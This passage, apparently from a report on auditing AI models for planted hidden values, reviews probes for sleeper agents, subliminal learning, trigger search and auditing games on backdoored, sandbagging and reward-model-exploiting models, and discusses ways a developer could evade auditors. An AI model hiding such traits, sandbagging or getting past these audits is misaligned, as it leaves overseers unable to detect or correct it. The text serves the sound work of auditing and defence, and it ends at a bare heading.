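Here h(x) stands for the activations at the last token of prompt x, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains in its review of the method. A high score suggests that the sleeper agent will misbehave. Anthropic reports AUROCs above 99% on Hubinger and colleagues' models and good results with several base models and triggers.

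Auditors can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but it has nothing to detect until a prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to probes in general. In the coverage formula, a probe raises q and leaves a unchanged, so it is more useful for monitoring real conversations, where the trigger does occur, than for a short audit.

False alarms remain a problem even with an AUROC of 0.99. If the scores again follow two normal distributions with equal variances, a threshold that catches half of the 700 daily activations would also flag about 5,000 of the ten million ordinary conversations, so about 1 alarm in 15 would be real. That is still far better than a monitor with 100,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers could realistically check every alarm. But the council would need either the weights or a developer willing to run the probe honestly.

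Probes may also work for judged conditions. The sleeper-agent probes respond to something about the coming misbehaviour, not to the trigger phrase, so the form of the trigger may not matter much. But most of the strong evidence comes from fixed triggers. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, internal features almost perfectly separated prompts with fixed triggers from controls in models trained to switch languages. *Curved Inference II* (2026) warns that such clean separation may be a side effect of how researchers insert backdoors. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods on their models and consider it an open question whether the probes work on models trained to resist them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that in the worst case, with a trigger as complex as a cryptographic function, no probe can generalise.

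A probe built from questions about danger may not detect when the buying assistant slightly favours one supplier, because the model may not represent that as dangerous. Auditors could build a probe from questions about unfairness or hidden interests, but they would need to test it on models with known commercial loyalties before trusting a negative result.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) tries probes differently, on test models whose hidden behaviour depends on the topic. Auditors ask the model about its goal and use a probe to judge whether its denial is deceptive, with or without first showing the model an example of its own triggered behaviour. If the probe proved reliable without the example, auditors would no longer have to find the trigger, though the method would work only on models that represent their denials as false.

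### Looking for judged conditions from the inside

Auditors may already suspect a particular behaviour and want to know what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how to find triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to a model's activations that make it perform the suspected action, then interpreted those changes to infer which circumstances would have the same effect. For the buying assistant, the action would be recommending Supplier A. The approach recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

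Haselhorst and colleagues don't require auditors to suspect any particular behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without the backdoor. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and add up the differences in their activations h across the layers ℓ:

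$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert.$$

They also use a version that compares only the direction of the activations. Auditors read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a common theme. They don't need a prompt that meets the condition exactly, because prompts with related meanings also tend to produce large differences.

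In one test, the backdoor activated only for users obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average for 518 groups of prompts, and prompts from people obsessed with other fiction scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither group met the condition for triggering the backdoor, but together their scores would give an auditor a good idea of what that condition was.

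Another of their backdoors, closer to a hidden political value, made the model favour redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On a scale where 1 means that the method ranked the most relevant groups of prompts at the top, it scored 0.62 for this backdoor, compared with 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.31 for random order. For political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, a model that people actually use, it scored 0.22, when random order would score 0.16. A method that scores this low could easily miss a subtle preference in a commercial model.

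The experiments also made detection easier, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. Auditors who know nothing about the condition might have no such prompts. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. No other prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary phrase, so the method offers little help when the trigger is a reference code, unless the auditors' prompts happen to contain it. Microsoft's scanner is the better tool for that case, and an auditor with access to the weights has good reason to run both.

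Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. In one version, the backdoor worked 48% of the time instead of always, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from 1st to 31st place out of 518. They conclude that a developer can't suppress the signal without weakening the behaviour, though they tested this on only one backdoor. But a developer might accept a preference for Supplier A that works half the time if auditors then have to read 31 groups of prompts instead of one. The bigger problem for the developer is probably that this version also activated in 8% of cases where it shouldn't have, which is often enough for auditors to find with black-box access alone.

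## Traits carried by innocuous-looking training data

Auditors with access to the training data will look for examples that praise Supplier A or recommend it too often. But a model can also pick up a preference through subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through training data with no visible connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and a later version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without the owl prompt. Both models started from the same initial weights. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*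 (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Broad misalignment also passed through number lists, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

The most informative control used a student with a different base model from the teacher's. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the lists had hinted at owls in a way any reader could understand, the Qwen model should have picked up the hint too. Later studies also train a control student on data from a teacher without the trait, to measure how much of the change comes from fine-tuning on such data regardless of the teacher's trait.

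### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher share starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's (as summarised in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small difference δ, and training reduces the squared gap between their outputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training prompts change with each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ, and a training step of size η changes the student's weights by

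$$\Delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The last expression measures how far the step moves the student in the teacher's direction. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the difference between the models has no effect on these outputs. This holds whatever the prompts are about, but it requires the student and teacher to share starting weights. A student built on a different base model differs from the teacher in many ways unrelated to the trait, so the calculation no longer applies.

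The theorem does not establish how far the student moves or whether the move shows in its behaviour. It also fits the owl experiment poorly, because a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so δ is zero. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Blank and colleagues (2026) explain that case by arguing that fine-tuning gives the student a fixed shift in its activations, with much the same effect as the teacher's prompt.

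### How reliable the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They varied the rank of the student's LoRA adapter, which limits how many independent changes the adapter can make to each weight matrix. Before training, students named cats in 9.5% of answers. After training on lists from a cat-loving teacher, they named cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

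They also found that the test has to resemble the training. Among students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's standard system prompt, the best named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Changing "Qwen" to "Claude" in the prompt for both training and testing raised the best result to 75.8%. Llama 3.1, Meta's model, showed almost no effect.

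Other studies suggest a much more general effect. Egan and colleagues passed on preferences for nine animals through eight kinds of data, including lists of names, colours and minerals, news summaries, and reasoning about everyday questions. Cloud and colleagues had already used one of the eight, maths reasoning, to pass on misalignment, but the other seven were new. All eight transmitted preferences, but unevenly. For example, news summaries made student models choose whales almost every time but had no effect on their preference for giraffes.

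Gisler and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4.1 nano that loved dolphins to paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only paraphrases that a judge model rated as highly faithful. Student models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. With teachers that loved other animals, the difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls. The dolphin effect was nearly as large (18.1 points) when the original sentences insulted dolphins. According to a second judge and some reading by hand, the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases.

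Much of this conflict comes from how researchers trained the students. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reproduced Nief and colleagues' curve when they used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and transmission fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly.

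The extra lists had to be new, because repeating the same lists was less effective. High-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 lists still showed a weaker preference for cats than students trained twice on 25,800 lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple way to account for the teacher's numbers. A student with plenty of capacity and few examples can memorise the lists instead, but this gets harder as the number of lists grows.

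This seems to refute the claim that the effect is specific to LoRA, at least for simple preferences. The effect may still depend on context, because Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same default system prompt as in training. Egan and colleagues' results, like Nief's, suggest that context matters. Their students trained on reasoning tasks barely showed the preference until the test questions asked for reasoning in the training format.

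Whether researchers detect transmission also depends on how they measure it. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured changes in the probability of each possible answer, which can reveal shifts too small to change the answer itself. Traits similar to the teacher's gained more probability than dissimilar ones in all 30 of their setups, including one with Llama 3.1.

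Training students on the same datasets in many ways, then testing them in matching and different contexts with both kinds of question, would probably resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. The effect's fragility offers auditors only limited reassurance, because a developer can try many settings, test each student and release the one that works, even if a researcher who tries one setting sees nothing. The developer also writes the system prompt that the council will use, so it can make the context match the one used in training.

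### Transfer between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred attitudes towards targets such as Catholicism and the United Kingdom from teacher models to student models of other families. Cloud and colleagues had failed to transfer a preference for owls between families using lists of numbers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues instead had the teachers answer ordinary instructions, and filtered out any answer that seemed to refer to the target.

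Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in this data, which people and judge models could often identify by reading it. Their own results support this. If so, much of this transfer isn't subliminal in the strict sense, because the data is visibly connected to the trait and the filters missed it. Filters can easily miss such connections. When Egan and colleagues asked a lion-loving teacher model for lists of human names, their first filter removed animal names but let through "Lionel" and "Leo", which a judge model had to catch.

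For data without such traces, a shared base model seems to matter a great deal, though it may not be strictly necessary. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer through number lists between models with different bases. Dubiński and colleagues found none when they tried to pass letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to Nvidia's Nemotron. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when they trained it directly on the task.

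### Which traits have passed so far

Most of the traits researchers have transmitted are simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues list a few others from earlier work, including sycophancy, answering in a particular language and a malicious persona. They also tested some harder traits.

Their backdoor experiment is the most relevant to an audit. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students only on the teachers' number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and neither did so on any other prompts. Results for the three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The lists contained neither the trigger nor any French, so a monitor like the one that flagged poisoned conversations in the narrow-loyalty experiment would have had nothing to flag.

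These students were trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which carry much more information than the number it output. A student trained only on the output numbers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. It reached 17.0%, then fell back to 8.5% by the end of training. Auditors who ask for training data should ask whether it included another model's probabilities, since these would not appear in a plain text file.

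Dubiński and colleagues also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

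None of these experiments transmitted a secret loyalty. Dubiński and colleagues name secret loyalties as a reason for concern, but they tested stand-ins because loyalties are hard to elicit and measure. The students fell short of their teachers in every experiment, so a broad loyalty passed on this way would probably be incomplete. If a model didn't learn to avoid getting caught, auditors would find it more easily.

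A plain preference for Supplier A is much closer to what researchers have demonstrated, but it still differs in two ways. Base models have learned a lot about owls and the United Kingdom, but may have learned almost nothing about a regional supplier. And in most of the tests the model names a favourite, while the buying assistant has to compare bids. However, the developer doesn't need a large effect. The 2.1-point increase for wolves is small for a research result, but it is not far short of the three-point tilt that gave Supplier A about 300 extra contracts a year in the earlier example.

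### What inspecting the data achieves

A developer who controls training needs to hide a trait in innocuous-looking data only if someone will inspect the data. If the auditors can't see the data, or see only what the developer selects, the developer can fine-tune the assistant on examples that openly favour Supplier A.

Inspection is more useful when auditors can confirm that they have all the data, because the developer then loses its easiest and most dependable method, which is to withhold some of it. It could turn to subliminal learning, but it would have to build a teacher from the right base, generate a lot of data and accept a weaker and less predictable result. It might also have to explain why it trained an assistant for public buyers on half a million lists of random numbers. Faithful paraphrases and news summaries would need no such explanation, so inspection makes evasion harder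 but not impossible. The developer could also use examples that are each harmless but generalise badly, as in Betley and Cocola's backdoors.

### Records of which model produced the data

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that generated it. Auditors could first list the datasets generated by models with the same base model as the buying assistant, since those datasets are the most likely to carry a hidden trait, and then run their name swaps on each of those models. A teacher usually shows the trait more strongly than its students, so it is easier to detect there. If the teacher picks Supplier A in 70% of matched comparisons and the assistant does in 53%, auditors need about 50 comparisons to detect the preference in the teacher and about 2,200 in the assistant, at the usual significance level and power.

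The records have to include the prompts as well as the models. In most of these experiments the teacher was an ordinary model with a sentence about owls or cats in its system prompt. An auditor who tested that model without the sentence would find nothing wrong with it.

The records also need to cover models that only selected the data. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, in which a teacher model with a biased prompt picks examples from an existing collection of human or machine text. Students trained on those examples can still acquire the bias. A record that lists only a respectable public dataset as the source would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that a biased model chose the examples.

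A dishonest developer can falsify records, but auditors who have the generating model's weights can partly check them. For a suspected prompt s, they can work out how much more likely the prompt makes the recorded outputs y, given the requests x:

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, s) - \log p(y_i \mid x_i)\Big].$$

D(s) is positive on average if the model generated the data with that prompt, and negative on average if it used no system prompt. Filtering the data afterwards can make this difference harder to detect, and the auditors would have to guess a prompt reasonably close to the real one. They could try the same sentence with the name of each of 50 suppliers and look for one that stands out. Dubiński and colleagues used a similar comparison, between a teacher and the original model, to find the number lists most characteristic of the teacher, so D(s) seems to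 track the trait. It is unclear whether it would expose a subtle commercial preference.

### Retraining a model on the data

Auditors can also fine-tune a clean model on a suspect dataset and see what it learns. They would train a second copy on similar data from a neutral source, then run the same matched comparisons on both. This takes little compute with small models. Each of Nief and colleagues' experiments took just under an hour on a single graphics processor, including data generation.

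The choice of model largely determines what the test can find. A small public model from another family may pick up traces of meaning like those in Draganov and colleagues' data, but it will probably miss a trait that depends on the starting weights. To detect such a trait, auditors need the buying assistant's own base model. The developer would have to hand over the weights or run the training itself, and retraining could be expensive if the model is large.

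The training method matters just as much. Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of synthetic data should consider how the developer will use it, because the same data can transmit a preference strongly in one configuration and hardly at all in another. Their cat lists would pass a test that used full fine-tuning and fail one that used a rank-1 adapter. Auditors should therefore test the data in a configuration that favours transmission, to see whether it carries a preference, and in the developer's own configuration, to see whether the released model is likely to have acquired it. They should also use the training format and the system prompt that customers will get, because the effect can fall sharply when the context changes.

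Auditors shouldn't test only for bias towards the supplier they suspect. In 75.3% of Zhao and Zhong's evaluations, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". A teacher that favours Supplier A might similarly produce an assistant that favours a sister company, or large national firms in general. Any bias towards a bidder in the retrained copy is therefore worth following up.

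A negative result is weak evidence when auditors have run the test only once. Nief and colleagues found that two datasets generated in the same way with different random seeds can transmit a trait to quite different degrees. A small shift toward the trait in one retrained copy may also be due to chance, so auditors need several retrained copies for both the test and the control.

### Finding an unknown trait with STIFLE

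Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, is meant for auditors who don't know what trait to look for. It assumes that the same teacher generated several datasets, each for a different task. Auditors fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and record how the weights change. The datasets teach different skills to different degrees, but if the teacher has a hidden trait, all of them should push the weights in the trait's direction by about the same amount. STIFLE therefore looks for the change that is most consistent across datasets, rather than the largest change.

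If Δ̄ is the average of the weight changes and S is their covariance across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Multiplying by S⁻¹ amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose a preference for Supplier A adds 1 unit on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and skill at summarising adds 5 units with a standard deviation of 2. In the plain average, the skill is five times as large as the preference. If the two vary independently, dividing by the variances gives 100 for the preference and 1.25 for the skill, so the result is almost entirely in the direction of the preference. Egan and colleagues prove that the method works in general if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any skill, doesn't rise and fall with the skills, and the datasets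 differ enough for their individual quirks to cancel out.

They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten tasks. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks and subtracted it from the weight changes. They report that some strength of subtraction removed the preference in every task without harming performance, although they had no performance measure for the coding task.

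To identify the trait, they pushed the weights several times further in the same direction, though pushing beyond that produced gibberish. In the examples they show, the model then mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. It also named the animal when asked which one it liked least. An auditor of the buying assistant might therefore learn that Supplier A is involved, but would need matched comparisons to find out whether the assistant favours or disfavours it.

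STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden trait. In these experiments, the teacher differed from the base model only in its system prompt, so the animal preference was the obvious thing for the datasets to share. A commercial teacher has probably been fine-tuned in many other ways, and its tone or formatting habits could easily be more consistent across datasets than a slight preference for Supplier A. Egan and colleagues present the method as a screening step, after which someone has to interpret the direction.

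Egan and colleagues also argue that STIFLE's main failure is fairly harmless, because a trait that passes unevenly between datasets won't appear reliably in the student. That is reasonable for accidental traits, but a developer who knows about STIFLE could put the preference into one dataset out of ten, where it would look like another quirk of that task. The developer could also tie the preference to a condition, and Egan and colleagues leave conditional traits such as backdoors to future work. Auditors who use STIFLE would still need to retrain on each dataset separately and test each result for every major bidder.

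## How often auditors find values that were planted on purpose

In most experiments so far, researchers tested a method on a model whose hidden trait they already knew. In a blind auditing game, one group of researchers, the red team, trains a hidden trait into a model, and another group, the blue team, tries to find it without being told what it is. The red team can check the blue team's answers, so researchers can measure how often a method works under these conditions. If the red team also includes some models with no planted trait, they can measure how often the blue team wrongly reports one.

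A game can't show how often auditors catch real concealment, because the red team may hide things much better or much worse than a commercial developer would. Games between people also produce very few results, because each person can play only once with a given model before knowing the answer. In most games the blue team knows that there is something to find, whereas auditors of the buying assistant may be looking at a product with no hidden values.

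### Four teams and a model that wanted high marks

The game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit errors in reward models. Developers often use these models, which are trained to imitate human ratings, to score replies in reinforcement learning. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude on documents claiming that reward models make these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude went on to exploit errors outside those 47, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The red team also trained it never to admit this aim.

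Four blue teams investigated the model. After exploring it freely, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the full list there or ask the model for it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

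Anthropic calls data access crucial in this game but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%, and the teams' access to the model itself also varied. The data was unusually revealing because it contained documents that explained the whole scheme. The buying assistant's developer does not need to write documents explaining why the assistant favours Supplier A.

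The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes to find the revealing data, and it used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ measures how active it is. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. The winning researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the active features until finding one that responded to passages about reward-model errors.

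Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to the same sentence worked as well as the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder was more useful in a harder test. When the researchers searched the data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette, they found only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors, and by switching these on and off, the researchers confirmed that they made the model add chocolate. Auditors could look at which features are active when the buying assistant recommends Supplier A. A feature for its developer's commercial interests would be a strong lead, but a sparse autoencoder may well have no feature for a regional supplier.

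### AuditBench: 56 models and ten guesses

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human blue team with an AI agent, which can repeat the same game without remembering the answer. They built 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others are closer to the Supplier A case. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

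Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations that show the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess its hidden behaviour, half with only examples of discreet answers and half with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. In a summary from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this second stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of the test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%.

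The investigating agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. Another model judges whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
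| Raw text for the model to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's side, in batches | 53.2% |
| Answers that the agent's helper begins and the model finishes, in batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box techniques that also appeared in the narrow-loyalty experiment, where auditors using them found nothing unless they knew the principal. In AuditBench, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent can follow up on anything odd. The helper seems to matter a lot, because the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

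The 58% figure averages over two types of model with very different success rates. On models trained on documents, the agent with the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. There are equal numbers of each type, so its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour has presumably learned to produce similar documents, so asking it to continue raw text is close to asking for its training data.

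The hardest models combined training on conversations with the stronger training against confession. The agent found the behaviour in 22.2% of attempts on these models, averaged over all the tools. It did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with ordinary chat, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer that wanted the buying assistant to favour Supplier A would have no reason to choose the easier types, so 22% is probably a better guide to this agent's chances than 58%.

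Even these rates overstate the auditor's success, because a run can count as a success when nine of the agent's guesses are wrong. An audit report that listed ten possible biases, at most one of them real, would not help a council much. The agent also knows that every model has a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure false accusations. The agent ran 896 times with each tool, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours, and a different 14 could easily give a different average.

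Sheshadri and colleagues also found a behaviour that nobody had meant to plant. In about a fifth of 11,060 investigation transcripts, the model carried on after its own reply and invented the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against confession. The data for that training contained an error that caused the behaviour. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. An auditor would have needed the training data to tell that the behaviour was unintended.

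### Tools that look inside the model

AuditBench also tested five white-box tools. One was a sparse autoencoder, with features collected from 50 generic prompts. Two used steering, the technique that researchers on evaluation awareness used to make a test look like real use. One of these steered the model from dishonest answers towards honest ones, and the other from bland answers towards ones that begin like a confession. The fourth tool, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word, to show what the model might have output without the later layers. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.

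On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two batch tools that don't use the model's internals.

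None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, perhaps because the generic prompts never mentioned one. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked much better. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A buying assistant prompted this way might invent buyers with unusually large contracts, or tenders that all contain one reference code. However, auditors using this technique must send text outside the normal chat format, which an ordinary customer account may not allow.

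Auditors who have the original model can also compare it with the fine-tuned one. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method by Minder and colleagues that averages the difference in activations between the two models over unrelated text, finds the words this difference corresponds to, and steers the model with it to bring out what fine-tuning added. The method works so well on typical test models that Minder and colleagues consider those models unrealistically easy to audit. Test models usually have one narrow behaviour added in one round of training, so almost everything in the difference relates to that behaviour. The buying assistant's difference from its base model would also reflect its tone, its knowledge of procurement law and much else. If the developer doesn't release the base model, auditors would need a substitute, such as Haselhorst and colleagues' retrained copy of a public model.

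*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on to make models report behaviours they have learned, even ones they would not otherwise mention. With it, AuditBench's agent did better than with any earlier black-box or white-box tool, so 58% is no longer the best result on the AuditBench models. Researchers trained the add-on on six categories of behaviour and tested it on models built by other researchers, which is encouraging. A slight preference for one bidder is still quite different from the behaviours in AuditBench, and nobody seems to have tested whether the add-on makes models report that kind of preference.

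### Why good evidence goes unused

AuditBench also checked each tool without the agent, by asking a judge model whether the tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent. AuditBench calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three explanations for it.

- Agents underuse tools. When the agent could give the model raw text to continue but had to write the text itself, it never did so in two thirds of attempts.
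- Noisy output distracts them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those agents spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.
- A clue is not yet a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handles the known tests. Its active features included one about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

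A tool can make some behaviours easier to find and others harder. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them, but it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60.

Part of the gap must be due to Haiku 4.5 being a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow it. The gap matters less when auditors already have a hypothesis. For example, they can test whether the assistant favours Supplier A by swapping the suppliers' names, without having to extract that idea from a list of features. The gap matters most when auditors don't know which bidder the assistant favours, or on what kind of contract.

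### A game with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran, which included innocent models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. It concerns abilities rather than values, but auditors face a similar problem because the model behaves one way when tested and another way when some condition holds.

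The red team supplied five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a secret signal. Both had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The other three did not hide any ability, but the red team had given two of them harmless oddities to confuse the investigators. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes changed language in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing.

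In the first phase, the blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
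|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the blue team had accused all three innocent models and caught only Oak. They reported that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only model fit to deploy. After phase two, they had caught Cedar and cleared Maple but had also cleared Oak, so they were right about two models out of five. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. The rules probably led them to overstate their confidence, since winning required assigning at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every innocent model, but that doesn't explain why they misjudged so many models.

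The blue team's expectations partly explain its mistakes. Yew was a small model that appeared to be large, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An automated analyst flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. The blue team also tried many prompts to see whether a model's scores would jump, but some innocent models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts.

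One white-box method, linear probes for deception, correctly gave Cedar consistently high scores, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to change its verdict. That caution was reasonable given what the team knew, because the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak. After the game, Taylor and colleagues examined Cedar and Oak with sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features, such as ones about acknowledging possible errors. But in the untouched Llama model that Cedar and Oak came from, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for evidence of deception even though the model had refused nothing.

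Training was the most effective method. When the blue team trained Cedar on a single correct answer from a test, its score on that test rose sharply. The team ran out of time to do the same with Oak on the hacking tasks, but a later experiment raised its score on them by about 35 points. Training sometimes also improved models that had not been made to underperform. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team continued to accuse it.

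Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, because training on the right answers does not harm a model that isn't sandbagging. A council could similarly fine-tune the buying assistant on fair recommendations, but this would probably work only if the examples included the contracts on which the assistant favours Supplier A. Training Oak on other kinds of task did not improve its performance on the hacking tasks, so training the assistant on small contracts might not remove a preference that affects large ones.

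The blue team had done better in an earlier practice game against simpler models. It caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the three innocent models. Those innocent models had no misleading oddities. Commercial models have plenty of oddities, so the later game is probably more realistic in this respect, even if the red team chose the oddities to mislead.

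### What an accusation is worth

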